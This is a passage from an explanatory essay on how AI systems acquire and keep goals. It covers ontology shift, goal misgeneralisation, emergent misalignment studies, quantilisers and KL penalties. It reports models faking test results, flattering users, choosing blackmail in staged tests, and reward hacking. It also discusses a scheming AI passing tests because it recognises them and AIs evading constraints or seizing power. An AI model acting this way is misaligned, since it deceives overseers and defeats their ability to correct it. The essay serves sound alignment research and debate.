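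This amounts to counting only failures at goals the agent has when it fails. On that count, Marian has no failures whether she paints the wall or gives up the goal, so either option is fine. Such an agent is conceivable, but it would be a poor optimiser, because it could deal with any hard task by giving up the goal. Seth Herd, in the same discussion, doubts that something with so little influence on action is a goal at all, and Southan accepts that this point needs more work.

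Another commenter argues that AIs will probably judge the future by their present goals anyway, because humans roughly do, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it makes instrumental convergence less general, since the thesis was supposed to apply even to minds radically unlike any we know. The timing problem therefore shows that the standard argument needs an assumption about how an agent evaluates the future, as well as the assumption that it is rational. It doesn't show that strong optimisers will let their goals drift.

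### When learning replaces the concepts in a goal

An agent that wants to preserve its goal also has to know what the goal is. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* describes how an agent built on a language model could get this wrong. Developers may keep reminding it of the user's current task, so that it acts as if the task were its main goal. It might later reflect on other evidence and conclude that its main goal is something else. Its behaviour could then change, though it is debatable whether its goal has changed or only its belief about its goal.

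A harder problem arises when an agent's goal uses concepts that its best theory of the world no longer contains. An *ontology* is a theory of what exists, and an *ontology shift* is a move from one such theory to another. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. Its first model of the world lists everyday objects such as desks and paperclips, and its utility is the number of objects labelled "paperclip". It then learns physics and adopts a model that lists only particles and fields. Nothing in the new model has that label, so the old utility function has nothing to count.

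The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, describes a natural repair. The AI finds a translation *f* from states in the new model to states in the old one, and defines its new utility as

U_new(s) = U_old(f(s))

The difficulty is choosing *f*. One translation might count any piece of steel with the right shape as a paperclip, while another counts only pieces that can hold sheets of paper together. Both count every ordinary working paperclip, so the AI may never have had to distinguish between them. But the AI would build different things depending on which it used. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms. If a suitably bent speck of 10,000 atoms counts, the same steel is enough for about 10¹⁸ tiny paperclips, all of them worthless under the second translation.

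A defender of fixed goals can reply that the goal was always about things in the world, so describing those things differently doesn't change it. Someone who wants a glass of water still wants the same thing after learning that water is H₂O. This is a good reply when the goal has one obvious translation into the new description. But the paperclip maker has to decide something its goal left open, and wanting to preserve the goal doesn't help, because it first has to decide which translation would preserve it.

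The same problem arises for human goals. Someone who wants to remain the same person might take this to mean keeping the same atoms. But swapping two identical atoms makes no physically distinguishable difference, so he may have to rethink what he wanted. Taylor finds the existing solutions to the translation problem unsatisfying, and suggests that some goals fit certain levels of understanding better than others. Paperclips seem a natural thing to want at around the human level, but less natural for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

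### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor uses ontology shift as one of several arguments for the *obliqueness thesis*, which rejects both *diagonality* and the strong orthogonality thesis. Diagonality is the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases, and the strong orthogonality thesis is the tractability version that Arbital defends. Taylor argues that an agent's values aren't neatly separate from the beliefs that improve with intelligence, so values tend to change as intelligence grows, but without all converging on the same goals.

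Taylor argues that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. For example, two AIs might have to decide how much wire the nail factory should store in case of a strike. One thinks the probability of a strike is 1/2 and values all nails equally. The other thinks it is 2/3, but values nails made during a strike half as much as other nails. Each AI weights nails by multiplying the probability of a strike, or of no strike, by the value of a nail made in that case. The first AI gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for both cases. The second gets 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 with a strike and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 without one. Both AIs weight the two cases equally, so they always make the same choice.

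This shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin, but not that learning changes values. Taylor considers it weaker than an argument from limited computing power. No real machine can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complex world, so less intelligent agents tend to have rough and inconsistent preferences. More intelligent agents have a reason to make theirs consistent. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ending up better off. Intelligence therefore affects how consistent an agent's values are. But consistency doesn't determine which city should come first, and a perfectly consistent agent could still have making paperclips as its goal.

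Taylor's preferred model is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market among a growing number of programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Bets on statements that can't be proved or refuted never pay out. Their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, but they still move as the market makes them consistent with everything else. Taylor suspects that values behave similarly.

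The analogy fits people well, since reading and argument often change what they care about. It is less convincing for an agent whose designers store its goal in a separate component. Taylor replies that theorists have repeatedly found flaws in such designs. Given enough computing power, a search inside the system can produce a sub-program with its own aims, which then takes over. This is a reason to doubt that a simple separation of goals and beliefs would last, but it doesn't rule out a better one. Taylor says the arguments on both sides are not mathematically rigorous.

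Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what the number measures. Wei Dai points out in a comment that the practical stakes hardly change. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of those values, it still matters a great deal which kind of superintelligence people build.

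### Would competition change the goals?

Taylor doesn't identify one direction in which all values drift. The philosopher Nick Land does. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) summarises Land's view, survival, resources and greater capability are what agents come to want for their own sake, not just tools for reaching other goals. The essay turns this into an argument about competition:

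1. Many agents will arise, improve themselves and compete in complex environments.
2. An agent with a narrow goal pays for keeping it. A paperclip maximiser has to translate "paperclip" into each new physics and turn down changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable.
3. An agent that values intelligence and open options for their own sake avoids these costs.
4. So agents that value capability itself will tend to win.

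Even a small disadvantage could matter. If two lineages of agents start at the same size and one grows 1% more per generation, it will be about 21,000 times as large as the other after 1,000 generations.

The essay offers humans as weak evidence. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration, and people with those drives went on to build rockets and particle colliders. A sceptic could say that rockets are only a new way of seeking status. The essay agrees, but counts this as support because the drive has taken a form far removed from its original one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that competition disfavours single-minded agents, because living things have to make trade-offs among many goals and obsession with one would confine an agent to a very small niche.

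But competition doesn't always favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The reply is true of ants, but programs might copy themselves and borrow useful tricks much faster than ants evolve.

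A more serious problem is that an agent with a fixed goal can use the same means as its rivals. A paperclip maximiser can do research and gather computing power for as long as the competition lasts, and make its paperclips afterwards. According to the essay, this is possible, but the agent's motives are unlikely to survive long reflection and repeated changes in its understanding of the world. Keeping the goal may be very little burden, however, because the agent can put off deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until it starts making them. An agent that values intelligence also has to translate its goal as its understanding changes, because "intelligence", like "paperclip", isn't a term of fundamental physics, and there are many different ways to have more of it.

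Competition might also end early, if one system gains control before selection has had much effect. That system could then keep whatever goal it has. The essay calls this possibility the real crux, but argues that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, so the pressure towards intelligence would continue. However, the winner could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. If it used its intelligence to make paperclips, no rival would be left to replace it, unless its copies drifted away from that goal and escaped its control. The outcome would then depend on how reliably the winner can copy itself and catch errors, which the essay doesn't estimate.

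Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also reply that it concerns only which designs are possible and how hard they are to build, not which ones outcompete the others. This is a fair complaint about the essay's title, but the essay concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. It disputes the forecast that real systems will keep narrow goals through training, self-modification and competition.

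The essay's selection argument, if it succeeds, implies that the winners would pursue intelligence itself rather than human values or paperclips. According to the essay, they might not care whether people survive. A paperclip maximiser would stop seeking computing power if more of it no longer led to more paperclips, but an agent that valued its own capability would not have that reason to stop.

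## Does training a strong optimiser give it alien goals?

Before an AI can protect its goals or lose them to competition, it has to acquire some, and current systems acquire theirs in training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give a superintelligence goals that are alien to humans and fatal to them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

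1. Training selects for behaviour, not for the motives behind it.
2. Many different motives would produce the behaviour that earns reward.
3. So an AI built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to work in training.
4. The world that best satisfies those drives contains almost nothing that humans value.
5. A superintelligence could take over the world and bring that about.

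Carlsmith compresses the first three steps into one premise, but it helps to keep them separate because the first two can be true while the third is false. An entry in the book's online supplement illustrates the three steps with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or more probably a mixture. Each of these preferences gets the barn painted during training, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI were much smarter or could choose its own surroundings.

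Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 doesn't follow from them alone, because wanting to do what the owner asked would also get the barn painted. Reaching it requires a reason to think that training usually produces the strange motives instead.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Training can give an agent the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in simple video games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained agent still acts capably in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

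In one of the games, the agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent treated collecting keys, an instrumental goal, as if it were a final one. It went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

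*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the game, explains why training did not prevent this. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake acts much like one that values only chests, so both earn nearly the same reward. With 10 keys and 3 chests, only the first agent makes long detours.

Langosco and colleagues also had to show that such an agent was pursuing a wrong goal, not just failing. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that τ came from an agent with some goal, and the other is that it came from a "device", a policy with no goal:

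p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, d ranges over possible devices, and η is the prior probability of each. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. In a small grid, an agent that walked to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of having a goal. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

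Another game, CoinRun, shows how hard it can be to tell which goal an agent has learned. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that predicted future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, so two parts of one small system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

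These results support step 2 well but are weaker evidence for step 3. "Collect keys" and "go right" are the wrong goals, but they are easy to describe in human concepts. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels also greatly reduced the error. Designers can use that remedy only if they know which situations to include, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face many that nobody included. The agents were also small networks that learned from video game screens and had never seen human text.

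### The analogy with evolution

For step 3, Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on biology. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave people desires for sweet food, sex and friendship, which tended to lead to children at the time. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy these desires without having children. Natural selection did not give people a general desire to leave as many descendants as possible. Few men donate sperm, for example, although doing so could give them hundreds of offspring.

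*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to the book, explains why this happened. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would have to understand winter, food and mating. Evolution could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts. The supplement predicts that *gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a neural network's numbers in small steps to improve its score, will produce similar urges. It suggests that chatbots already have one, an impulse to flatter users.

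Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this argument would also apply to our own descendants, whom selection and upbringing will change. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and minds with anything worthwhile in them are rare, then people should also try to prevent their descendants from changing. Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it will change faster. He replies that culture can also change human values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care about speed in clock time.

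The parallel between AIs and future human generations holds only if we can't infer anything about later goals from training or selection. Human descendants will probably have many familiar values, even if the details are surprising, because they will start with human brains and human parents, whereas a neural network starts with random numbers. Someone can therefore worry about AI without condemning every future generation, but that worry depends on how human an AI has become by the time reward starts to shape its goals.

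Hanson also doubts that the results of selection are so unpredictable. In a comment on his review, Falk Lieder argues that people could have foreseen the taste for sweeteners, because any mind with limited resources needs quick ways to detect that it has reached an important subgoal, such as finding nutritious food. These detectors check only a few features, so something new with the same features will set them off. The agent that collected useless keys fits this description. Erich Grunewald replies that the theory explains ice cream but would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. If both are right, researchers could predict that an AI's goals will go wrong in new settings, and roughly where, but not all the goals it will end up with.

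Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the analogy itself. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests test in 2019. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they compare it to learning within a lifetime. With that kind of learning, they say, you do get what you train for. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

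Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, too little to store a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people genuinely honest or friendly were a simpler way to make them look trustworthy. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so it needs this shortcut less and can produce friendly behaviour without friendly motives.

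Neither side's conclusion follows from the difference alone. Finer control makes it easier to fit the behaviour in training, but the argument is about different motives that would produce the same behaviour in training. The child who disapproves of interest also brings human instincts to the lesson, including a wish to belong. On the other hand, Yudkowsky and Soares weaken their analogy by insisting that the two processes work so differently. If gradient descent does not have the limits that shaped human motives, the human case is a poor guide to the motives it will produce. The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* offers what may be a better comparison, between training and the work of breeders, who choose which traits to keep. Breeders have made most dogs friendly, though they started with wolves, which already lived in groups.

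### Human concepts before reward

A language model learns human concepts in pretraining, before reward shapes its behaviour. Carlsmith uses this to distinguish AI training from evolution, which could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. The squirrel needed an urge because it could not understand the plan, and this explanation for strange drives applies much less to a system that can understand it.

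Training may not select the right concept even when the model has it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* notes that the training data often cannot distinguish what helps the user from what makes the user say that it helped. A model understands both, and reward for approval may favour the second, which explains the flattery well. But wanting approval is a very human motive, so the example shows that training can select a bad goal from among human concepts, without showing that it produces an alien one.

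Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that learning from human text makes a model human. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* asks readers to imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. Learning this would not make her drunk, and she would predict less well if she were. In the same way, a model can predict angry or kind people without being angry or kind itself. The supplement describes the character that users meet as a mask over something that isn't very human-like.

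The analogy is a good argument that a predictor can differ from the people it predicts. But the difference may not matter once developers have trained the model to play one character nearly all the time. If a system plans, refuses and writes code as that character, the character's motives are a good guide to what it will do, at least until something makes it stop playing the character. Researchers can study how far the character controls the system by changing the character and seeing what else changes.

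### Characters from human text

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues accidentally made a well-behaved model misaligned in 2025. They *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

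Betley and colleagues then trained the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a computer security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference must have come from what the context implied about whoever was supplying it. Secretly giving a user insecure code suggests a malicious person, while supplying it for a security class suggests a teacher. We would expect this result from a system that had learned about kinds of people from human text and used that knowledge to decide how to act.

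In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the villain persona. They fine-tuned four models whose weights anyone can download on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They trained control models on good answers about the same subjects. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another AI grade the replies. After harmful training, 17% to 35% of the replies were misaligned, depending on the model and subject. No control model gave more than one misaligned reply in 240 (0.42%).

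They next used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with particular kinds of text. Harmful training had strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a chatbot into being "evil". Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model caused it to give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. About a fifth of the features they selected had some effect of this kind, while randomly chosen features had almost none. When the researchers searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

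But training on those human-written pages did not reliably make a model misbehave, while training on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the question-and-answer form, or the AI's phrasing, must matter as well as the subject. This gives the actress analogy some support, because a model can learn to continue stories about villains without becoming one, but starts to misbehave when it learns to answer as a villain.

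Other work suggests that the model already had the villain persona before the bad training began. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training use the same small set of internal directions, which the model already had. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to a model without that training produced it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues likewise found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that training finds general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour limited to one task.

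This fits poorly with step 3. If training produced an arbitrary set of drives, training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code should have different, unpredictable side effects. Instead, both produce something like a stock villain. Most of the harmful features that Vetter and colleagues identified involve pursuing power and control, which is hardly reassuring, but that goal looks much more human than alien.

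The villain is not always a consistent character, though. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Explaining the second group as hypocrites, a familiar human type, risks explaining nothing, because any combination of behaviour and self-description could be called a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, the trained model may be partly a broken imitation of people, and harder to predict than a villain.

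All these experiments also start with a model that already imitates people and then train it a little more. They are weaker evidence of what long reinforcement learning would do to its goals when the reward depends on results and not on imitating people.

### Do the failures look alien?

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also from the book's supplement, lists failures that it says look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts. They include models that chose blackmail in staged tests, a coding model that apologised for faking test results and then did it again, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions.

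Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all distinctly human. People cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. Carlsmith largely agrees. In the cases of dangerous misbehaviour he knew of in 2025, the models mostly seemed to be trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or to play a recognisable character, though some may have valued survival or power for its own sake. In a talk that December, he added that nobody had yet seen an AI scheme to take over because it had reasoned that it was an alien whose favourite world would be worthless to humans.

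The supplement has stranger examples. One AI model playing Minecraft, a building game, repeatedly walled other players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. Conversations between two chatbots can turn into gibberish. These examples show that the systems are odd, but not that they have alien goals. Protecting people is a familiar aim, and gibberish may not serve any goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model's usual good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives, because developers trained it to behave well. Work by Dubiński and colleagues, described in *Knowingly Wrong*, lends this some support. They found that apparent cures for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data, only hid it. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their harmful training.

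Barnett and colleagues object that this way of arguing makes the theory unfalsifiable. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison has limits, because we trust the coworker partly because of long experience with other people, and we have no such experience with AI. Their complaint about how the book uses evidence is fairer. If the book dismisses a model's good behaviour as a product of training, the model's bad behaviour may be a product of training too. Carlsmith similarly says that people who treat bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should treat their absence as evidence that it is easier.

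Researchers could still test the theory, at least on systems that are not deliberately hiding their motives, by putting a model in many new situations and seeing whether its choices stop following any human concept. Carlsmith notes that a similar test on early humans would have quickly shown that they did not value reproduction for its own sake. He still finds it plausible that such tests will show that current AIs have quite alien motives, partly because some of the private reasoning models have produced is very strange. The failures recorded so far neither establish nor rule out such motives.

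### Must alien goals be dangerous?

Even if training produces alien drives, the book's conclusion depends on what a system does with them. In the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI with values close to ours could still be disastrous. A superintelligence might have nearly every human value but lack a preference for novelty. It would then have no reason to avoid filling the future with copies of one excellent day.

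Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI that optimises the long-run future as hard as it can needs almost exactly the right values, and that current methods are unlikely to give it those values. But he thinks this is a reason not to build such an AI, which Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign*. He would not trust a human in that position either. The danger in step 4 therefore comes largely from the position, and only partly from how alien the AI is.

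He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and reject *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These AIs would mainly judge actions, not long-run outcomes. Suppose the AI that runs the nail factory is told to raise output over five years without deceiving the safety inspectors. It should discard any plan that involves deceiving them, even if one lie now would save it from telling five later, because it isn't trying to minimise lies, whether its own or other people's. It should then look for the most productive plan among those that remain.

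An AI with an alien motive might still be safe. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. For the AI to be safe, schmonesty only has to rule out the dangerous lies that the AI has a chance to tell. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether an odd hypothetical case counts as lying and both be trustworthy in practice. He compares this with a program that sorts photographs of cats reliably even though its concept of a cat is slightly off. The same error could matter much more if the program had to design the most cat-like thing possible.

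The book argues that AIs will be ambitious anyway, because an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that is open-ended, and so will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI could want more without deciding to take it, since its aversion to rogue actions or the risk of failing could outweigh the ambition. This is a good reply for systems that people can still restrain, but it is less reassuring if a superintelligence could take over easily and in many different ways, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

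Carlsmith also describes difficulties with his own proposal. People will want some AIs to pursue results over years, as the factory's owner does, and such an AI has a reason to look for ways around its constraints. If it is forbidden to lie to the inspectors, it could overwhelm them with accurate but useless documents, or build a second AI that does lie. Forbidding one of these methods may only lead it to try another. The constraints also need the right weight, because an AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when enough is at stake, while one that cares too much may be so afraid of misleading anyone that it stops being useful.

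An AI's motives must also hold up the first time it really could seize power, after being tested only in situations where it couldn't. The more alien those motives are, the harder it is to predict whether they will. A scheming AI could behave well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested. When a questioner at the talk suggested that future systems may search much harder through their possible plans, Carlsmith agreed that this was a good reason to worry. A hard search is likely to find the unusual options on which honesty and schmonesty differ.

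Carlsmith points out, however, that nobody has shown that small errors in such constraints usually lead to catastrophe. There are arguments that slightly wrong values become disastrous when a powerful system optimises the world for them, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong aversion to seizing power will let an AI seize it. This is a gap in the book's case, though not evidence that such an aversion will hold. Carlsmith calls relying on alien motives in superintelligent systems extremely scary. He hopes that less powerful AIs, which people can test and restrain, will help researchers find another way to build the more powerful ones.

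## How far must strong optimisation depart from human behaviour?

The harder a system searches through possible plans, the more likely it is to find one that no person would have chosen. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, which takes a random action from the best few per cent of those a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an alternative to the expected utility maximiser, which takes the best action it can find, however bizarre. Taylor's design lets us calculate how unusual the chosen plans have to be and how much danger that could add.

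### The quantiliser

A quantiliser needs a utility function, a fraction q and a distribution D that gives the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their total probability under D is q. It then chooses one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1 it imitates people. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that can use only actions people might take.

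Suppose the people who run the nail line choose among its 1,024 switch settings at random. A quantiliser with q = 1/128 keeps the best eight settings and picks one of them. Each of the eight had a probability of 1/1,024 and now has a probability of 1/8, so it has become 128 times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the general rule that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

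Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Here Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Two properties follow from this rule. One concerns how far the quantiliser departs from people, which the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) × log₂(Q(a)/D(a))

This is the average, over the actions the quantiliser takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Since each has become 1/q times as likely, the divergence is log₂(1/q) bits, or 7 bits in the example. (It is slightly less if the cut-off falls in the middle of an action.)

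If people achieve a result with probability p, a system that always achieves it must diverge from human behaviour by at least log₂(1/p) bits, because it has to put all its probability on actions to which people give a total probability of only p. It need not diverge any further than this to achieve the result every time.

The other property limits harm. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

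Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If it chooses from the best tenth of actions, for example, the limit is ten times the human level.

Suppose one in a billion of the plans people would choose leads to a disaster. With q = 0.001, a departure of about 10 bits, the quantiliser's chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most one in a million. At 20 bits, the limit is about one in a thousand. From about 30 bits onwards, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

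An empty bound doesn't show that harm is likely. The quantiliser's risk of disaster reaches the bound only if every disastrous plan is among the best fraction q, which could happen if the highest output came from running the machines past their safe speed. If disasters have nothing to do with output, the rate stays at one in a billion however small q is. If they come mostly from carelessness that also lowers output, selecting for output makes the plans safer. Predicting the harm at 40 bits therefore requires knowing how the dangerous plans rank by output, which can't be worked out from the number of bits.

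### When the bound fails

The bound assumes that anything the utility function leaves out can only do harm. Carey shows that if the omitted effects can also be arbitrarily good, only pure imitation (q = 1) has any guarantee. For example, the factory's workers might take some risks but also spend an hour a day checking the boiler. If the utility function counts only nails, selecting for output could discard the checks and keep the risks.

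Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A quantiliser that chooses from the best tenth of actions makes each action at most ten times as likely as it is in human behaviour, but it can make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely. If a disaster depends on the whole sequence, and people would cause it one time in a billion, the bound on its probability exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

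*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random choice will very probably be fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But somebody has to estimate how many are rotten and decide how much risk to accept. Confirming a disaster rate of one in a billion by observation alone would require observing billions of human plans. A language model trained on human text might supply the distribution D, but that text also includes the words and actions of many villains.

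Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games with flawed rewards. Maximisers exploited the flaws in all three. For instance, a simulated hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in every game, but clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot. In a pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that the programs only approximated true quantilisers, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show how far a practical version can fall short of it.

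### Choosing the best of n samples

Language models already use a method much like quantilising. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes *n* answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The usual formula for how far this departs from the model's ordinary answers is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits.

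Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice, but it can be far off when there are few possible answers. If a model outputs "heads" half the time and the scorer rates heads higher, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, however many samples the model produces.

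Best-of-n also limits the risk of harm, because the chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the *n* answers is. The risk is therefore at most *n* times that of a single answer. If one answer in a billion is harmful, choosing from 1,000 samples again gives a risk of at most one in a million. Reaching 40 bits this way would take about 3 trillion samples, or about 95,000 years at one per second. Training can go much further because it changes the distribution the samples come from.

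More selection also makes scoring errors matter more. A scorer may be accurate for typical answers, but the winner becomes less typical as *n* grows, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by treating one established scoring model as the true standard and selecting answers with other models trained on its preferences. The winner's quality by that standard eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Selecting less strictly, by sometimes passing over the top-scoring answer, reduced the problem.

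### Penalties for leaving the starting model

When developers use reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The trained model then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model‖starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to its starting point will also stay where the reward is accurate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail. They write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on whether the rewards have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, a model can have an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like.

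For example, suppose an ordinary answer has a 1/t² chance of earning a reward above *t*. A new model could earn at least a million on one answer in 100,000 and otherwise behave as before, which would raise its average reward by at least about 10. These high-reward answers originally had a probability of one in a trillion, so they have become ten million times as likely. But the new model still gives them so rarely that the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 bits. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding *t* is e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 14 bits.

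If the huge rewards come from errors, the new model can be almost no more useful than the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimisation achieves nothing, though it need not cause a disaster. The example also shows why a small KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard than a quantiliser's bound. A quantiliser limits how much likelier any single action can become, while KL divergence is an average and can stay small even when a rare action becomes enormously more likely.

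When the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, the penalty works much better, and relaxing it makes the true value grow without limit in Kwa and colleagues' model. They tested two reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward string in 1% of its outputs would incur a penalty of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, so the string would hardly be worth exploiting.

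It is less clear whether training would find the models in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues say that this depends on how training proceeds, and that a reward with an upper limit prevents this particular failure. A pass-or-fail score on a program's tests has such a limit. A model can still learn to fake the tests, but it can't earn more than a pass by doing so. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either.

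### How far reinforcement learning moves language models

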